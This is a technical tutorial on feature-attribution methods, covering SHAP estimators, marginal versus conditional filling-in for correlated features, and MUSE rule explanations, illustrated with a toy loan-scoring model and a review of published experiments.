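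Wettenstein and colleagues also found a faster way to calculate path-dependent values. Suppose there is a probability p that we already know the applicant's debt when we learn their income. Income adds 0.25 if we don't know the debt and 0.40 if we do, so on average it adds 0.25 + 0.15p. Averaging this over all values of p from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley value, 0.325. Larger trees give a longer polynomial in p, but Wettenstein and colleagues found that evaluating it at eight values of p was enough to reach the limit of the computer's precision.

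On 12 tree models built with XGBoost, a widely used library, Quadrature-TreeSHAP was between 1.06 and 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP on an ordinary processor. For interactions between pairs of features, it was 3.8 to 58 times as fast. The XGBoost project has merged the code for the release after version 3.2.0, and the SHAP package will use it automatically for XGBoost models. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) reports an implementation that was faster than the graphics-card version of Quadrature-TreeSHAP in 17 of 18 tests. Both calculate the same path-dependent values, so the choice between them affects only the running time.

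### Estimating the values from fewer coalitions

For most other models, software estimates the Shapley values from a sample of the coalitions. KernelSHAP picks coalitions in proportion to their regression weights, so it favours very small and very large ones. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) proposes a small change called Leverage SHAP, which picks a coalition size at random, with every size equally likely, and then a random coalition of that size.

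Musco and Witter prove that the number of coalitions Leverage SHAP needs grows only slightly faster than the number of features. The guarantee is weaker for models that a linear function fits poorly. All the regression-based estimators in their experiments were also less accurate for such models, so models with strong feature interactions require more sampled coalitions.

Musco and Witter compared the methods on eight datasets, using tree models so that TreeSHAP could compute the exact attributions. The table shows the typical error on three of these datasets with ten coalitions per feature, as a percentage of the overall size of the attributions (the square root of their median squared error).

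| Dataset | Basic KernelSHAP | KernelSHAP in the SHAP package | Leverage SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 20% | 7% | 3% |
| NHANES | 19% | 6% | 5% |
| Communities | 30% | 13% | 10% |

Most of the improvement comes from optimisations that the SHAP package already had. One is *paired sampling*, in which the estimator queries each coalition along with its complement, the set of all features the coalition leaves out. In Leverage SHAP, this alone cut the squared error by a factor of about four or more.

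The loan model shows why pairs work so well. Knowing everything instead of nothing raises the estimate by 0.55, and knowing income instead of debt raises it by 0.10. Half the sum of these two differences is 0.325, the value for income, and half the gap between them is 0.225, the value for debt. Shapley values depend only on such differences between opposite coalitions. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) introduced OddSHAP, which uses this fact to fit a more flexible formula with the same number of queries. *PolySHAP* (2026) also goes beyond KernelSHAP's linear formula by adding interaction terms, and reports more accurate estimates than KernelSHAP.

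Tests on tree models might favour estimators that suit trees. *Verified SHAP* (2026) checked this by comparing estimates with exact SHAP values for neural networks, on datasets where nobody had been able to calculate them before. Leverage SHAP still beat KernelSHAP. But TreeMSR, which approximates the model with a set of trees (*Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, 2025), did well on some datasets and badly on others. Leverage SHAP therefore looks like the safer choice when nothing is known about the model.

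All of these estimators decide how to sample before seeing any results. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) instead chooses each new pair of coalitions based on the results from earlier pairs. In tests on 15 explanation problems with between 13 and 111 features, it was more accurate on average than six other estimators at every sample size. It matched the accuracy of OddSHAP, the next best, with as few as half the queries.

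Choosing the coalitions takes time too. With up to 1,024 queries, ShapleyOG took less than a minute to choose them, even with 111 features, but with 8,192 queries it took about 15 minutes on the larger problems. OddSHAP reaches the same accuracy sooner if each query takes a hundredth of a second, but ShapleyOG is more accurate for the same total time if each takes a tenth of a second or more. ShapleyOG did worse than simpler methods on a few of the problems with 20 features or fewer.

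### Long prompts for language models

Language models process text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. To measure how much each token in a prompt contributed to the answer, the user first has to express the answer as a number, such as the probability that the model assigns to a particular reply. The user also has to decide how to represent an absent token. Deleting the token and replacing it with a neutral symbol define different value functions, and both can produce text unlike anything people write.

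A prompt of 2,000 tokens has 2^2000 coalitions, a number with 603 digits. Even ten coalitions per token would take 20,000 queries to explain one answer, which is 33 minutes at a tenth of a second per query, or more than five hours at one second. It's also hard to know how accurate the result would be. Rundel and colleagues' language-model test used IMDB film reviews and had only 14 features. Their largest test had 1,024, and they leave open whether their method keeps its advantage on very large problems.

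The practical solution is to use fewer, larger units. Someone who wants to know which part of a long prompt led to an answer can treat each paragraph or document as one feature. With 14 documents, there are few enough coalitions to calculate exact values. If one document gets most of the credit, they can divide it into sentences and repeat the calculation.

The choice of units also affects the result, as the choice of superpixels does in LIME. Suppose the prompt contains three facts, and the model can't give the answer if any of them is missing. If each fact is its own unit, each gets a third of the credit. If two of the facts are in one paragraph and the third is in another, and the paragraphs are the units, each paragraph gets half. The paragraph with two facts then gets less than the two thirds those facts would get as separate units, so a paragraph's score isn't necessarily the sum of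 its token scores.

### Reading the charts

A chart for a single prediction usually starts at the average output and adds one bar per feature until it reaches the prediction. For our applicant, the chart starts at 0.35, income raises the total to 0.675, and debt raises it to 0.9.

The units need checking first, because SHAP's software for trees explains the model's "raw" output by default, and for many classifiers this is the logarithm of the odds, not a probability. On that scale, a contribution of +1 raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but a probability of 95% only to 98%.

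To describe a whole dataset, people often calculate SHAP values for every case and average their absolute values (that is, ignoring the signs). A bar chart then shows one average per feature. The loan applicants fall into four groups:

| Applicants | Income | Debt | Homeowner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable income, low debt | +0.325 | +0.225 | 0 |
| Stable income, high debt | +0.175 | −0.225 | 0 |
| No stable income, low debt | −0.325 | +0.075 | 0 |
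| No stable income, high debt | −0.175 | −0.075 | 0 |
| Length of bar | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0 |

The bar chart correctly ranks income above debt. It doesn't show whether low debt raises or lowers scores, or that debt's attributions are three times as large for people with a stable income as for everyone else. No applicant has a debt attribution of 0.15 or −0.15.

Averages also hide large but rare effects. Suppose the bank's model subtracted 0.5 from the score of anyone with a fraud warning, and one applicant in 100 had one. That applicant's attribution would be −0.495 and everyone else's would be +0.005, so the bar would be about 0.01 long. A feature that moved every applicant's score up or down by 0.01 would have a bar of the same length. If the bank dropped features with short bars, it could remove the fraud warning from its model.

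A *summary plot* keeps the individual attributions. Each feature has a row, and each case is a dot in that row. The more the feature raised the output for that case, the further right the dot is. The dot's colour shows whether the case's value for the feature is high or low, and dots pile up where many cases have similar attributions. In the fraud example, the plot would show one dot far to the left of the other 99. For debt, it would show four clusters of 25 dots, with all the low-debt applicants on the right.

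Lundberg and colleagues made a summary plot in 2018 for a model of the risk of death over 20 years, using health records from 9,932 people. Age mattered most overall. Systolic blood pressure had a large effect only for a minority of people with high readings, who formed a long tail on the right. Several other measurements had similar tails on the right but none on the left, which means an extreme result could raise the predicted risk a lot but not lower it much.

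A *dependence plot* helps show why two people with the same feature value get different attributions, which a summary plot doesn't show. It puts the feature's value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis. If the dots spread out vertically at one value, the feature interacts with others. In the mortality model, the same high blood pressure added more risk for younger people than for older ones. In the loan model, low-debt applicants would appear at two heights, 0.225 and 0.075, depending on their income. The 0.075 is easy to misread, because debt has no effect on those applicants' scores.

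Averages can also hide faults in a working system. SHAP can divide a model's error, instead of its prediction, among the features. In 2019, Lundberg and colleagues tried this on a model that predicted how long hospital procedures would take. They deliberately swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through the data. The swap was not visible in the model's overall error over time, but the plot for one of the two rooms changed sharply at that point. The same kind of plot also revealed a temporary error in the configuration of the hospital's electronic records, a real fault that nobody had noticed.

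## Filling in absent features when features are correlated

The SHAP values in the last section came from marginal filling-in, which ignores the known answers. When features are *correlated*, meaning that one helps to predict another, this method creates unrealistic applicants. For example, to find the value of knowing only that our applicant has low debt, we gave all 100 applicants low debt and kept their other answers. Half of them then had low debt and no home, a combination that none of the bank's real applicants has.

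Conditional filling-in averages only over the applicants who match our applicant on every known feature. If we know only that the applicant owns a home, we average over the 50 homeowners. They all have low debt, so their average score is 0.5 instead of 0.35.

| Known features | Marginal value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Income | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Debt | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Homeowner | 0.35 | 0.5 |
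| Income and debt | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Income and homeowner | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Debt and homeowner | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All three | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The columns differ only where we know about the home but not the debt. With the conditional values, income adds 0.25 in the two orders where it comes first and 0.40 in the other four, which averages **0.35**. Debt adds nothing in the three orders where it comes after homeowner, because we have already worked out the debt from the home. In the other three it adds 0.15, 0.15 and 0.30, so it averages **0.10** over all six. The same calculation gives homeowner **0.10**.

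The total is still 0.55, but a feature that the formula never uses now gets as much credit as the debt feature. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes the same effect in a linear model, where conditional Shapley values give a feature with a coefficient of zero as much credit as a correlated feature that the model uses.

### One name for several methods

Lundberg and Lee (2017) defined SHAP with conditional averages, but KernelSHAP uses marginal ones, under the simplifying assumption that the features are independent. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum pointed out this difference between the definition and the software in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019). Someone who reads the 2017 paper and then runs KernelSHAP can easily misinterpret the numbers.

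The uniqueness theorem doesn't help to choose between the versions, as Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) point out in *The many Shapley values for model explanation*. Our applicant's values under each are:

| Filling-in | Where the absent values come from | Income | Debt | Homeowner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | One imaginary applicant with a 0 in every column | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Marginal | All 100 applicants | 0.325 | 0.225 | 0 |
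| Conditional | Applicants who match on the known features | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Causal, if low debt leads to home ownership | What would follow from setting the known features | 0.325 | 0.225 | 0 |
| Causal, if home ownership leads to low debt | What would follow from setting the known features | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

A fixed baseline is simple, but the results depend on how the bank codes its form. If the bank coded high debt as 1 and low debt as 0, the all-zeros applicant would have low debt, like ours. Debt would then get 0 and income would get 0.8, even though the model's decisions would be the same. This is one reason *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) prefers to start from the average output.

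Causal filling-in requires a *causal graph*, a diagram of which features influence which others. Setting a feature changes the features it influences but not those that influence it. If low debt leads people to buy homes, making someone a homeowner doesn't change their debt, so the homeowner feature gets no credit for the prediction. If owning a home leads people to pay off their debts, the homeowner feature gets as much credit as debt does. The bank can't tell from its records which graph is right.

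*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight variants in a study with fraud analysts. One draws each absent feature separately, which also breaks the correlations among the absent features.

### How many of the applicants are impossible

An input is *off-distribution* if it is unlike any the real data would produce. For the loan model, that means any applicant whose homeowner and debt values differ. Marginal SHAP with eight coalitions and 100 background applicants makes 800 queries. Of these, 200 are off-distribution, which is half of the queries in the four coalitions that include either debt or homeowner but not both.

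LIME does worse because it draws each column separately. About 2,500 of its 5,000 probes are impossible applicants, and they get 49% of the weight at the default kernel width. A narrower kernel doesn't solve the problem, because the probes closest to our applicant differ in only one answer, and changing only debt or only homeowner always gives an impossible applicant. *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about LIME's coefficients. Each describes a change in one feature while the others stay fixed, which is unrealistic if the features tend to change together.

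These probes do no harm in the loan example, because the formula treats every combination sensibly. In fact, they are how marginal SHAP and LIME find out that the model ignores homeowner. But a model trained on real data may behave strangely on inputs unlike its training cases. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, give the example of a dataset whose third feature is always the product of the first two. Marginal filling-in will almost always break that rule, so the explanation depends on guesses the model never had any reason to get right. (Someone who wants to hide a model's bias can also exploit this.)

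### The case for marginal filling-in

Janzing and colleagues distinguish between a fact about a person and the number entered into the model. Changing a person's debt might change whether they own a home, but anyone can change the debt entry without changing the homeowner entry, and the model's output depends only on the entries. An explanation of the model should therefore describe what happens when we set some entries and let the others vary as they usually do. This is marginal filling-in, and it doesn't require a theory of how debt affects home ownership.

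This partly answers the objection about impossible applicants, because the model can still take their feature values as input. It also explains why Janzing and colleagues think it is a mistake to try to "improve" SHAP with better conditional averages.

Conditional filling-in can suggest that a model uses a feature when it doesn't. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but conditional SHAP also gave credit to the other seven. If the law had forbidden the model to use one of those seven, an auditor might have wrongly accused its developers of using it.

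This is consistent with the rule that a feature which adds nothing gets nothing, because the rule concerns what a feature adds to the *value function*. Under conditional filling-in, learning that our applicant owns a home raises the estimate from 0.35 to 0.5, so homeowner adds something even though the model ignores it.

Chen and colleagues tested whether marginal or conditional SHAP values would be more useful to loan applicants. They trained a logistic regression to predict defaults at LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and ranked each applicant's features by each kind of SHAP value. They then set up to ten of the top features to their averages, one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when they followed the marginal ranking.

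Marginal SHAP had a built-in advantage in this test. In a linear formula, a feature's marginal SHAP value is its coefficient multiplied by its distance from the average, which is how much the output changes when the feature moves to the average. Still, the conditional ranking can lead an applicant to change something the model ignores. Conditional SHAP assigns 0.10 to our applicant's home ownership, but selling the home would leave the score at 0.9 if their debt stayed low.

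### The case for conditional filling-in

Replacing debt with homeowner in the bank's formula leaves all 100 scores unchanged, but it changes our applicant's marginal SHAP values to 0.325 for income, 0 for debt and 0.225 for homeowner. The conditional values stay at 0.35, 0.10 and 0.10. In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) consider it an advantage of conditional filling-in that two models get the same explanation if they behave identically on all real cases.

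The choice between marginal and conditional SHAP values matters most for discrimination. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to predict from census data whether people earned more than $50,000, and then retrained it with a penalty for depending on sex. The new model made the same predictions for 98.5% of the data, but its marginal SHAP value for sex was zero. The conditional values for the two models were similar. The zero correctly shows that the new model doesn't depend directly on the sex input, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know whether the model still treats men and women differently.

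Frye and colleagues also created a test in which they knew the right answer. They generated 10,000 artificial cases with 20 features each, normally all noisy readings of the same hidden value. In 1% of cases, the first five features pointed to the opposite value. A model learned to detect these outliers perfectly, and a correct explanation had to rank those five features highest. A quarter of the marginal explanations failed when there was very little noise, and two thirds failed at the highest noise level. The conditional explanations failed much less often. Marginal filling-in mixes values from different cases, which creates new outliers.

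This example fairly demonstrates the danger, but it favours conditional filling-in. The model's only task was to detect broken correlations, and Frye and colleagues could calculate the conditional distributions exactly because they had written the formulas that generated the data.

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, developed ways to estimate conditional values from ordinary data. In one simulation with ten features, their best method had an average error of 0.20, compared with 1.18 for KernelSHAP. But they measured error against the exact conditional values, so the result doesn't show that explanations should use conditional values. Janzing and colleagues' experiments likewise don't show that explanations should use marginal values, because they used linear models and treated the marginal value, the coefficient times the feature's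 distance from its average, as the truth.

In the same simulation, TreeSHAP's error was also 1.18, so its path-dependent version is not a reliable substitute for conditional SHAP. Path-dependent TreeSHAP cannot attribute any of a prediction to home ownership if the tree never splits on that feature.

Conditional values are more clearly useful when the model is only a means of studying the data. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a Lasso model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking the genes by conditional SHAP values found more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal values. But marginal SHAP did about as well when they switched to Elastic Net, a kind of regression that spreads its coefficients over correlated features. Fitting that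 model took seconds, while preparing the conditional values took six hours.

### Neither choice suits every use

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between marginal and conditional filling-in a "catch-22". Marginal filling-in makes the explanation depend on the model's output for inputs it was never meant to handle. Conditional filling-in requires additional models of how the features relate to one another, and the explanation is only as good as those models.

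The simplest estimate averages the model's output over the cases that match exactly on the known features, and Sundararajan and Najmi show that it can fail badly. If the bank recorded income, debt and home value to the penny, probably nobody else would match our applicant on even one of them. The first feature we learned would then identify the applicant and receive all the credit. Averaged over the orders in which we could learn the features, each would get the same share, whatever the model did. Counting near matches avoids this, but the attributions then depend on how close a match must be.

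Conditional values also depend on which features the user includes. If we leave homeowner out of the explanation because the formula doesn't use it, income's value falls from 0.35 to 0.325 and debt's rises from 0.10 to 0.225, which is more than the 0.20 that debt and homeowner had together. The values change because income comes first in a third of the orders with three features, but in half of them with two. Kumar and colleagues warn that two fairness audits of the same model could differ only because they included different features.

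One remedy uses causal knowledge to restrict the orders in which features are added. If we know that low debt leads to home ownership, we can consider only the orders in which debt comes before homeowner, and homeowner then gets zero attribution. But Kumar and colleagues object that this makes the results sensitive to how much the user knows, or assumes, about causes.

Marginal filling-in is the better default for explaining a bank's decision to an applicant, because the applicant is asking about the model. It requires checking that the model behaves sensibly on the off-distribution inputs it creates. Conditional filling-in is better for finding out what information the features carry, if there is enough data to estimate how they are related.

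### The Bank of England staff simulation

Cickovic and Serafino reported in *Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post on the Bank of England's staff blog, that correlation between features severely degrades common explanation methods. They generated two datasets of 50,000 rows and 50 features, one with independent features and one with correlated ones. Most of the correlations were weak, with a median absolute value of about 0.20. In both datasets, the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise.

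They fitted a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient boosting model and a neural network to each dataset. They then explained each model with SHAP, LIME, partial dependence plots (which show how the average prediction changes with one feature) and permutation importance (which measures how much accuracy falls when one feature's values are shuffled). For the top ten features, they compared each method's ranking with the ranking of the weights used to generate the data. A score of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

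Over 500 repetitions, the scores were close to 1 for independent features. With correlated features, the median typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs had negative scores. The methods sometimes ranked features that were truly among the top three outside the top ten. Cickovic and Serafino conclude that the methods make it hard to identify what drives a model's behaviour.

The simulation doesn't establish that conclusion, because it compares the explanations with the weights that generated the data, not with what the fitted models use. Suppose that repayment really depends on income and debt, but the bank's model has learned

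score = 0.1 + 0.2 × income + 0.3 × income × debt + 0.3 × income × homeowner

This model gives all 100 applicants the same scores as before. Marginal SHAP gives our applicant 0.325 for income and 0.1125 each for debt and homeowner, which describes the model fairly. But this explanation would do badly if judged against the true drivers of repayment, because homeowner isn't one of them.

Chen and colleagues' gene experiment shows this can happen in practice. When they changed the model but not the explanation method, marginal SHAP identified more of the true genes. Salih and colleagues also found that SHAP ranked features differently across four models of heart-attack risk with similar accuracy. Body mass index ranked seventh of ten features in one model and last in two others.

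For a linear model, a feature's marginal SHAP value is its coefficient times its distance from the average, so the formula contains no correlations. If Cickovic and Serafino had used their own generating formula as the black box, correlation could not have affected its marginal SHAP values. With a fitted linear regression, correlation can affect them only by making the coefficients less accurate. The post doesn't report how close the fitted models came to the true weights, or which version of SHAP it used, so we can't tell how much of the fall came from the models and how much from the explanations.

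The simulation does support a narrower warning that a SHAP or LIME ranking can be badly wrong as a list of what drives the *outcome*, even with mild correlations and plenty of data.

### Grouping correlated features

Cickovic and Serafino recommend explaining groups of related features, such as credit behaviour, instead of individual ones. In the loan example, if debt and homeowner count as one feature, SHAP always fills them in together, so it never creates an impossible applicant. Income gets 0.325 and the group gets 0.225, whether filling-in is marginal or conditional and whether the formula uses debt, homeowner or both.

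This calculation treats the group as a single player, as *groupShapley* (2021) does. Aas and colleagues instead calculate a value for each feature and add up the values in each group. The two approaches can give different results. For our applicant, adding up the conditional values gives the group 0.20 instead of 0.225.

Adding up the features' SHAP values by group afterwards also doesn't settle whether to fill in absent features conditionally or marginally. Aas and colleagues explained a model of mortgage defaults that used 28 features of people's bank accounts, sorted into 12 groups. For one borrower, the group that raised the predicted risk most under conditional filling-in lowered it most under marginal filling-in. Nobody knows the true SHAP values for this model, so the example shows only how much the choice can matter.

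Real features rarely divide as neatly as debt and homeowner. Aas and colleagues group features by the strength of their rank correlations and use the same groups for every borrower so that explanations are comparable. They acknowledge that other groupings are possible. If features in different groups are correlated, SHAP still creates some unrealistic cases. A group's total can also hide large effects that cancel out, such as +0.3 for one feature and −0.3 for another.

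The main drawback is that a group explanation is less specific. A rejected applicant can learn from it that "debt and housing" counted against them, but not that paying off the debt would help and buying a home would not. Grouping is a good way to avoid claims that the data can't support, but an applicant who wants to know what to change also needs to see the effect of changing each feature.

### What to report

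Sarpong and Commey argue that attributions mean something only relative to the assumptions behind them, so a report should state those assumptions. For SHAP on correlated data, it should include:

- the filling-in rule, and the software setting that selects it
- the baseline or background data
- for conditional filling-in, how the user estimated the relationships between features, and for causal filling-in, the causal graph
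- the features that share the credit, and any groups
- the strongest correlations and, for marginal filling-in, a rough idea of how many probes are off-distribution

For our applicant, the note could read, "These are marginal SHAP values, computed with all 100 applicants as background data. Debt and homeowner have the same value for every applicant, and a quarter of the model queries used combinations of feature values that no applicant has."

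When time allows, calculating both marginal and conditional values is also worthwhile, because comparing them shows how much the filling-in method affects each feature's value. In the mortgage data, the two nearly agreed for features that were almost independent of the rest, and differed widely for features with many strong correlations. When they differ, the reader needs to know whether a reported value is marginal or conditional, since the two measure different things.

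## Producing a MUSE explanation

MUSE uses only the cases in a dataset and the label the model gives to each, whereas LIME and SHAP run the model on altered cases. MUSE therefore avoids the off-distribution inputs described in the last section, but it can't show how the model behaves on them.

### From labels to nested rules

The first step is to run the black box on every case in the dataset and record the labels. For the bank, that gives 25 approvals and 75 refusals.

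MUSE then needs conditions to build rules from. A single test such as "income = 1" or "age ≥ 50" is a *predicate*, and a condition is one or more predicates joined by "and". Lakkaraju and colleagues find candidate conditions with Apriori, a standard algorithm for finding combinations that occur often in a dataset. Apriori keeps the single predicates that hold for at least 1% of the cases, joins them into pairs, keeps the pairs that reach 1%, and so on. A combination can't be more common than its parts, so Apriori can skip most combinations. The 1% threshold also keeps rare conditions out of MUSE's rules. If one applicant in 200 had a fraud warning, no rule could refer to the warning, even if the bank's model always declined such people.

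From these candidates MUSE builds a *two-level decision set*, which is a set of rules (q, s, c). Here q is the outer condition, or *subspace descriptor*, which names a group of cases. The inner condition s picks out some of that group, and c is the label for cases that meet both conditions. On the page, rules with the same q appear under one heading. For the loan model, MUSE could produce these four rules:

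- If the applicant has a stable income:
  - if debt is low, approve
  - if debt is high, decline
- If the applicant has no stable income:
  - if debt is low, decline
  - if debt is high, decline

The rules have no order. *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (2017), which describes a forerunner of MUSE with the same format, contrasts this with a decision list, where each rule begins with "else if" and can be understood only after reading all the rules above it.

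A case can match several of MUSE's unordered rules, or none. If it matches several, MUSE uses the one that agrees with the black box most often. If it matches none, MUSE assigns the default label, the black box's most common label among the training cases that no rule covers. Defaults can make an explanation very short. The single rule "if income is stable and debt is low, approve", with "decline" as the default, reproduces all 100 of the bank's labels but gives no reason for the 75 refusals.

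When the user names the features that should define the groups, MUSE uses only those features in the candidates for outer conditions. The candidates for inner conditions don't change. If the bank names income, the headings can only be "stable income" and "no stable income".

### How MUSE scores a set of rules

MUSE compares sets of rules on five counts:

| Term | What it counts | Better if |
|---|---|---|
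| Predicates | Predicates in all the rules, counting an outer condition again for each rule under it | Low |
| Feature overlap | Features that appear in both an outer and an inner condition, over all pairings of the two | Low |
| Rule overlap | Cases that two rules both cover, over all pairs of rules | Low |
| Cover | Cases that at least one rule covers | High |
| Disagreement | Cases that a rule covers but labels differently from the black box | Low |

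The feature-overlap term is there to keep the two levels distinct, so that the outer conditions describe groups and the inner ones describe what the model does within them. The score is a weighted sum:

score = λ₁ (P − predicates) + λ₂ (O − feature overlap) + λ₃ (O′ − rule overlap) + λ₄ × cover + λ₅ (F − disagreement)

P, O, O′ and F are upper bounds on the counts and keep every term from going below zero. They depend on the number of cases and candidates, and are the same for every explanation of the same data.

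The user also has to set three limits. In their experiments, Lakkaraju and colleagues allowed at most 20 rules, seven predicates in any one condition and five different outer conditions.

With all the weights at 1 and the constant upper bounds left out, the four loan rules score 92. They cover 100 applicants, use eight predicates and have no overlaps or errors. The single approval rule scores 23, because it covers 25 applicants and uses two predicates. MUSE ranks the longer explanation higher because applicants who get only the default label don't count towards cover.

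When cover and disagreement have equal weights, a case that a rule mislabels scores the same as one that no rule covers, because it gains one point for cover and loses one for disagreement. Someone who cares more about errors than about uncovered cases needs to give disagreement more weight than cover.

### Debt or home ownership

If we replace debt with homeowner in the four rules, the new rules also reproduce all 100 labels and score 92. MUSE cannot determine which feature the model uses, because the two columns are identical and MUSE has no other information.

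The highest possible score is actually 94, and these three rules achieve it:

- If debt is low:
  - if income is stable, approve
  - if income is not stable, decline
- If debt is high:
  - if the applicant doesn't own a home, decline

The last rule must have an inner condition, and "doesn't own a home" is true of everyone with high debt. Using that condition means the set needs one fewer rule, while repeating debt instead would lower the score for feature overlap. Every set of rules that scores 94 uses home ownership in a similar way. So with equal weights and no features named by the user, the best explanation of the loan model always includes a feature that the model doesn't use. A loan officer could easily read the last rule as a policy about high-debt applicants without homes.

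Naming income as the feature of interest rules out this particular explanation, but the inner rules can still use either debt or homeowner.

The two sets of four rules both have 100% fidelity on the bank's records, but they differ on people who aren't in those records. Suppose a renter with a stable income and low debt applies. The model gives them 0.9 and approves the loan. The debt rules predict this correctly, but the homeowner rules predict a refusal. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove more generally that an explanation with perfect fidelity can still mislead people about whether to trust a model.

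The bank can settle the question by querying the model on all eight combinations of answers. The debt rules would still match all eight labels, while the homeowner rules would match only six. This again relies on impossible applicants, so it carries the same risks as marginal SHAP and LIME. Those risks seem acceptable here because the question is about the model and a handful of queries is enough to answer it.

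### The guarantee of one fifth

Finding the set of rules with the highest score is computationally hard, so Lakkaraju and colleagues use a local search. It starts with the best single rule, then deletes or exchanges rules for as long as this raises the score by more than a tiny factor. It then repeats the search on the rules it hasn't used, and keeps the best result of four rounds. (In the printed pseudocode, every exchange removes at least one rule, so the set could never grow beyond one. Anyone implementing MUSE has to allow exchanges that only add a rule.)

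The paper claims that this procedure always reaches at least

1 / (k + 2 + 1/k + δ)

of the best possible score, where k is the number of limits and δ is a small positive number. With three limits, this is about 0.19, or roughly a fifth.

A fifth of the best score sounds like a weak but useful promise. However, the score includes the upper bounds, and these are enormous. For the loan model, take the six single predicates (two for each feature) as candidates at both levels. There are then 36 pairs of an outer and an inner condition. The paper's formulas give upper bounds of 72 for predicates, 36 for feature overlap, 100 × 36² = 129,600 for rule overlap and 3,600 for disagreement. With all weights at 1, the full scores are:

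| Explanation | Score |
|---|---|
| The three rules with the highest score | 133,402 |
| The four rules on income and debt | 133,400 |
| No rules at all | 133,308 |
| The four rules with every label reversed | 133,300 |

A fifth of the best score is about 26,700. An empty explanation and one that is wrong about every applicant both get 99.9% of the best score. The guarantee therefore doesn't rule out any explanation a user would want to avoid.

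More candidates make this worse. If Apriori also supplies every combination of predicates that occurs among the applicants, there are 20 candidates at each level. The upper bounds then add up to about 16 million, while the best rules still add only 94.

The proof of the guarantee also has gaps. It requires each limit to be a *matroid*. Among other things, this means that if two sets of rules both respect the limit and one is larger, we can always add some rule from the larger set to the smaller one without breaking the limit. The limit on outer conditions doesn't have this property. Suppose it allows only one outer condition. A set with one rule under "stable income" respects the limit, and so does a set with two rules under "no stable income". But adding either of those two rules to the first set would give it a second outer condition. The paper's limit of five fails in the same way if the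 smaller set has one rule under each of five conditions and the larger has six rules under a sixth.

The proof also requires the score to be *submodular*, meaning that adding a rule to a set never raises the score more than adding it to a smaller set contained in that one. Feature overlap breaks this requirement. If a set has one rule, with income outside and debt inside, adding a rule with "high debt" outside lowers the score by a point, because debt now appears at both levels. If the set already has another rule under "high debt", it has already lost that point, so the same new rule lowers the smaller set's score for overlap but not the larger set's.

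None of this means that the search finds bad rules. In the loan example, the smallest improvement that it accepts is far below one point, so the large constants wouldn't stop it from looking for better rules. But any assurance about quality has to come from the settings and from checking the result. Lakkaraju and colleagues set aside 5% of the data for tuning. They start every weight at 100 and lower the weights one at a time for as long as the explanation meets three targets:

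- rules cover at least 95% of the cases
- no more than 5% of the cases match several rules
- the explanation gives the black box's label in at least 85% of cases (the paper's wording is garbled here, but this seems to be what it means)

These targets are much more informative than the guarantee, since the empty explanation fails the first one. They are also easy to report. A MUSE explanation should come with its cover, overlap and fidelity, preferably measured on cases that were not used to choose the rules or the weights.

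### The experiments in the 2019 paper

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested MUSE on records of about 86,000 bail decisions, 21,000 high-school students and 33,000 people screened for depression. They report results in most detail for a five-layer neural network trained on the depression data.

MUSE was compared with Interpretable Decision Sets (IDS) and Bayesian Decision Lists (BDL), two methods that normally learn rules directly from data but were trained here on the network's labels. The comparison also included a version of LIME that fits small sets of rules instead of linear formulas. MUSE reached a fidelity of about 80% with an average of 10 predicates per rule, while the others needed at least 20. IDS and MUSE needed similar numbers of rules to reach a given fidelity. The MUSE and IDS rules covered 95% to 98% of cases, with little overlap.

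However, a rule with ten predicates is long, and a fidelity of 80% is hard to judge without knowing how common each label was. In the loan data, an explanation that predicted "declined" for every applicant would have a fidelity of 75%.

The researchers also simulated users who name features of interest. They picked features at random, ran MUSE with them, and compared it with versions of IDS and BDL that learned separate rules for every combination of those features' values. Over 100 runs, MUSE needed 22% fewer rules than IDS and 38% fewer than BDL for the same fidelity. This supports choosing the groups and the rules together, as MUSE does, because it can leave two groups merged when the model treats them alike.

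Three studies also involved people. In the first, 33 participants each saw one explanation of the depression model and answered five questions about the model, such as whether they could be sure it would label a 65-year-old woman healthy. In the second, 11 participants answered five questions using MUSE explanations customised to the features in each question.

| Explanation | Correct answers | Average time per question |
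|---|---|---|
| MUSE, customised | 98.3% | 78 seconds |
| MUSE | 94.5% | 160 seconds |
| IDS | 89.2% | 231 seconds |
| BDL | 83.7% | 369 seconds |

The differences in time are large, but those in accuracy are not, given the size of the study. If the 33 people were split evenly, each group gave 55 answers, and the MUSE group got about three more right than the IDS group.

The researchers marked answers against the explanation rather than the neural network, so someone who correctly read a wrong rule got full marks. The study therefore measures how readable the rules are, and a reader needs the fidelity figures to know whether the rules match the network. The customised version also had an advantage that users may not have in practice, because the researchers already knew which features each question was about.

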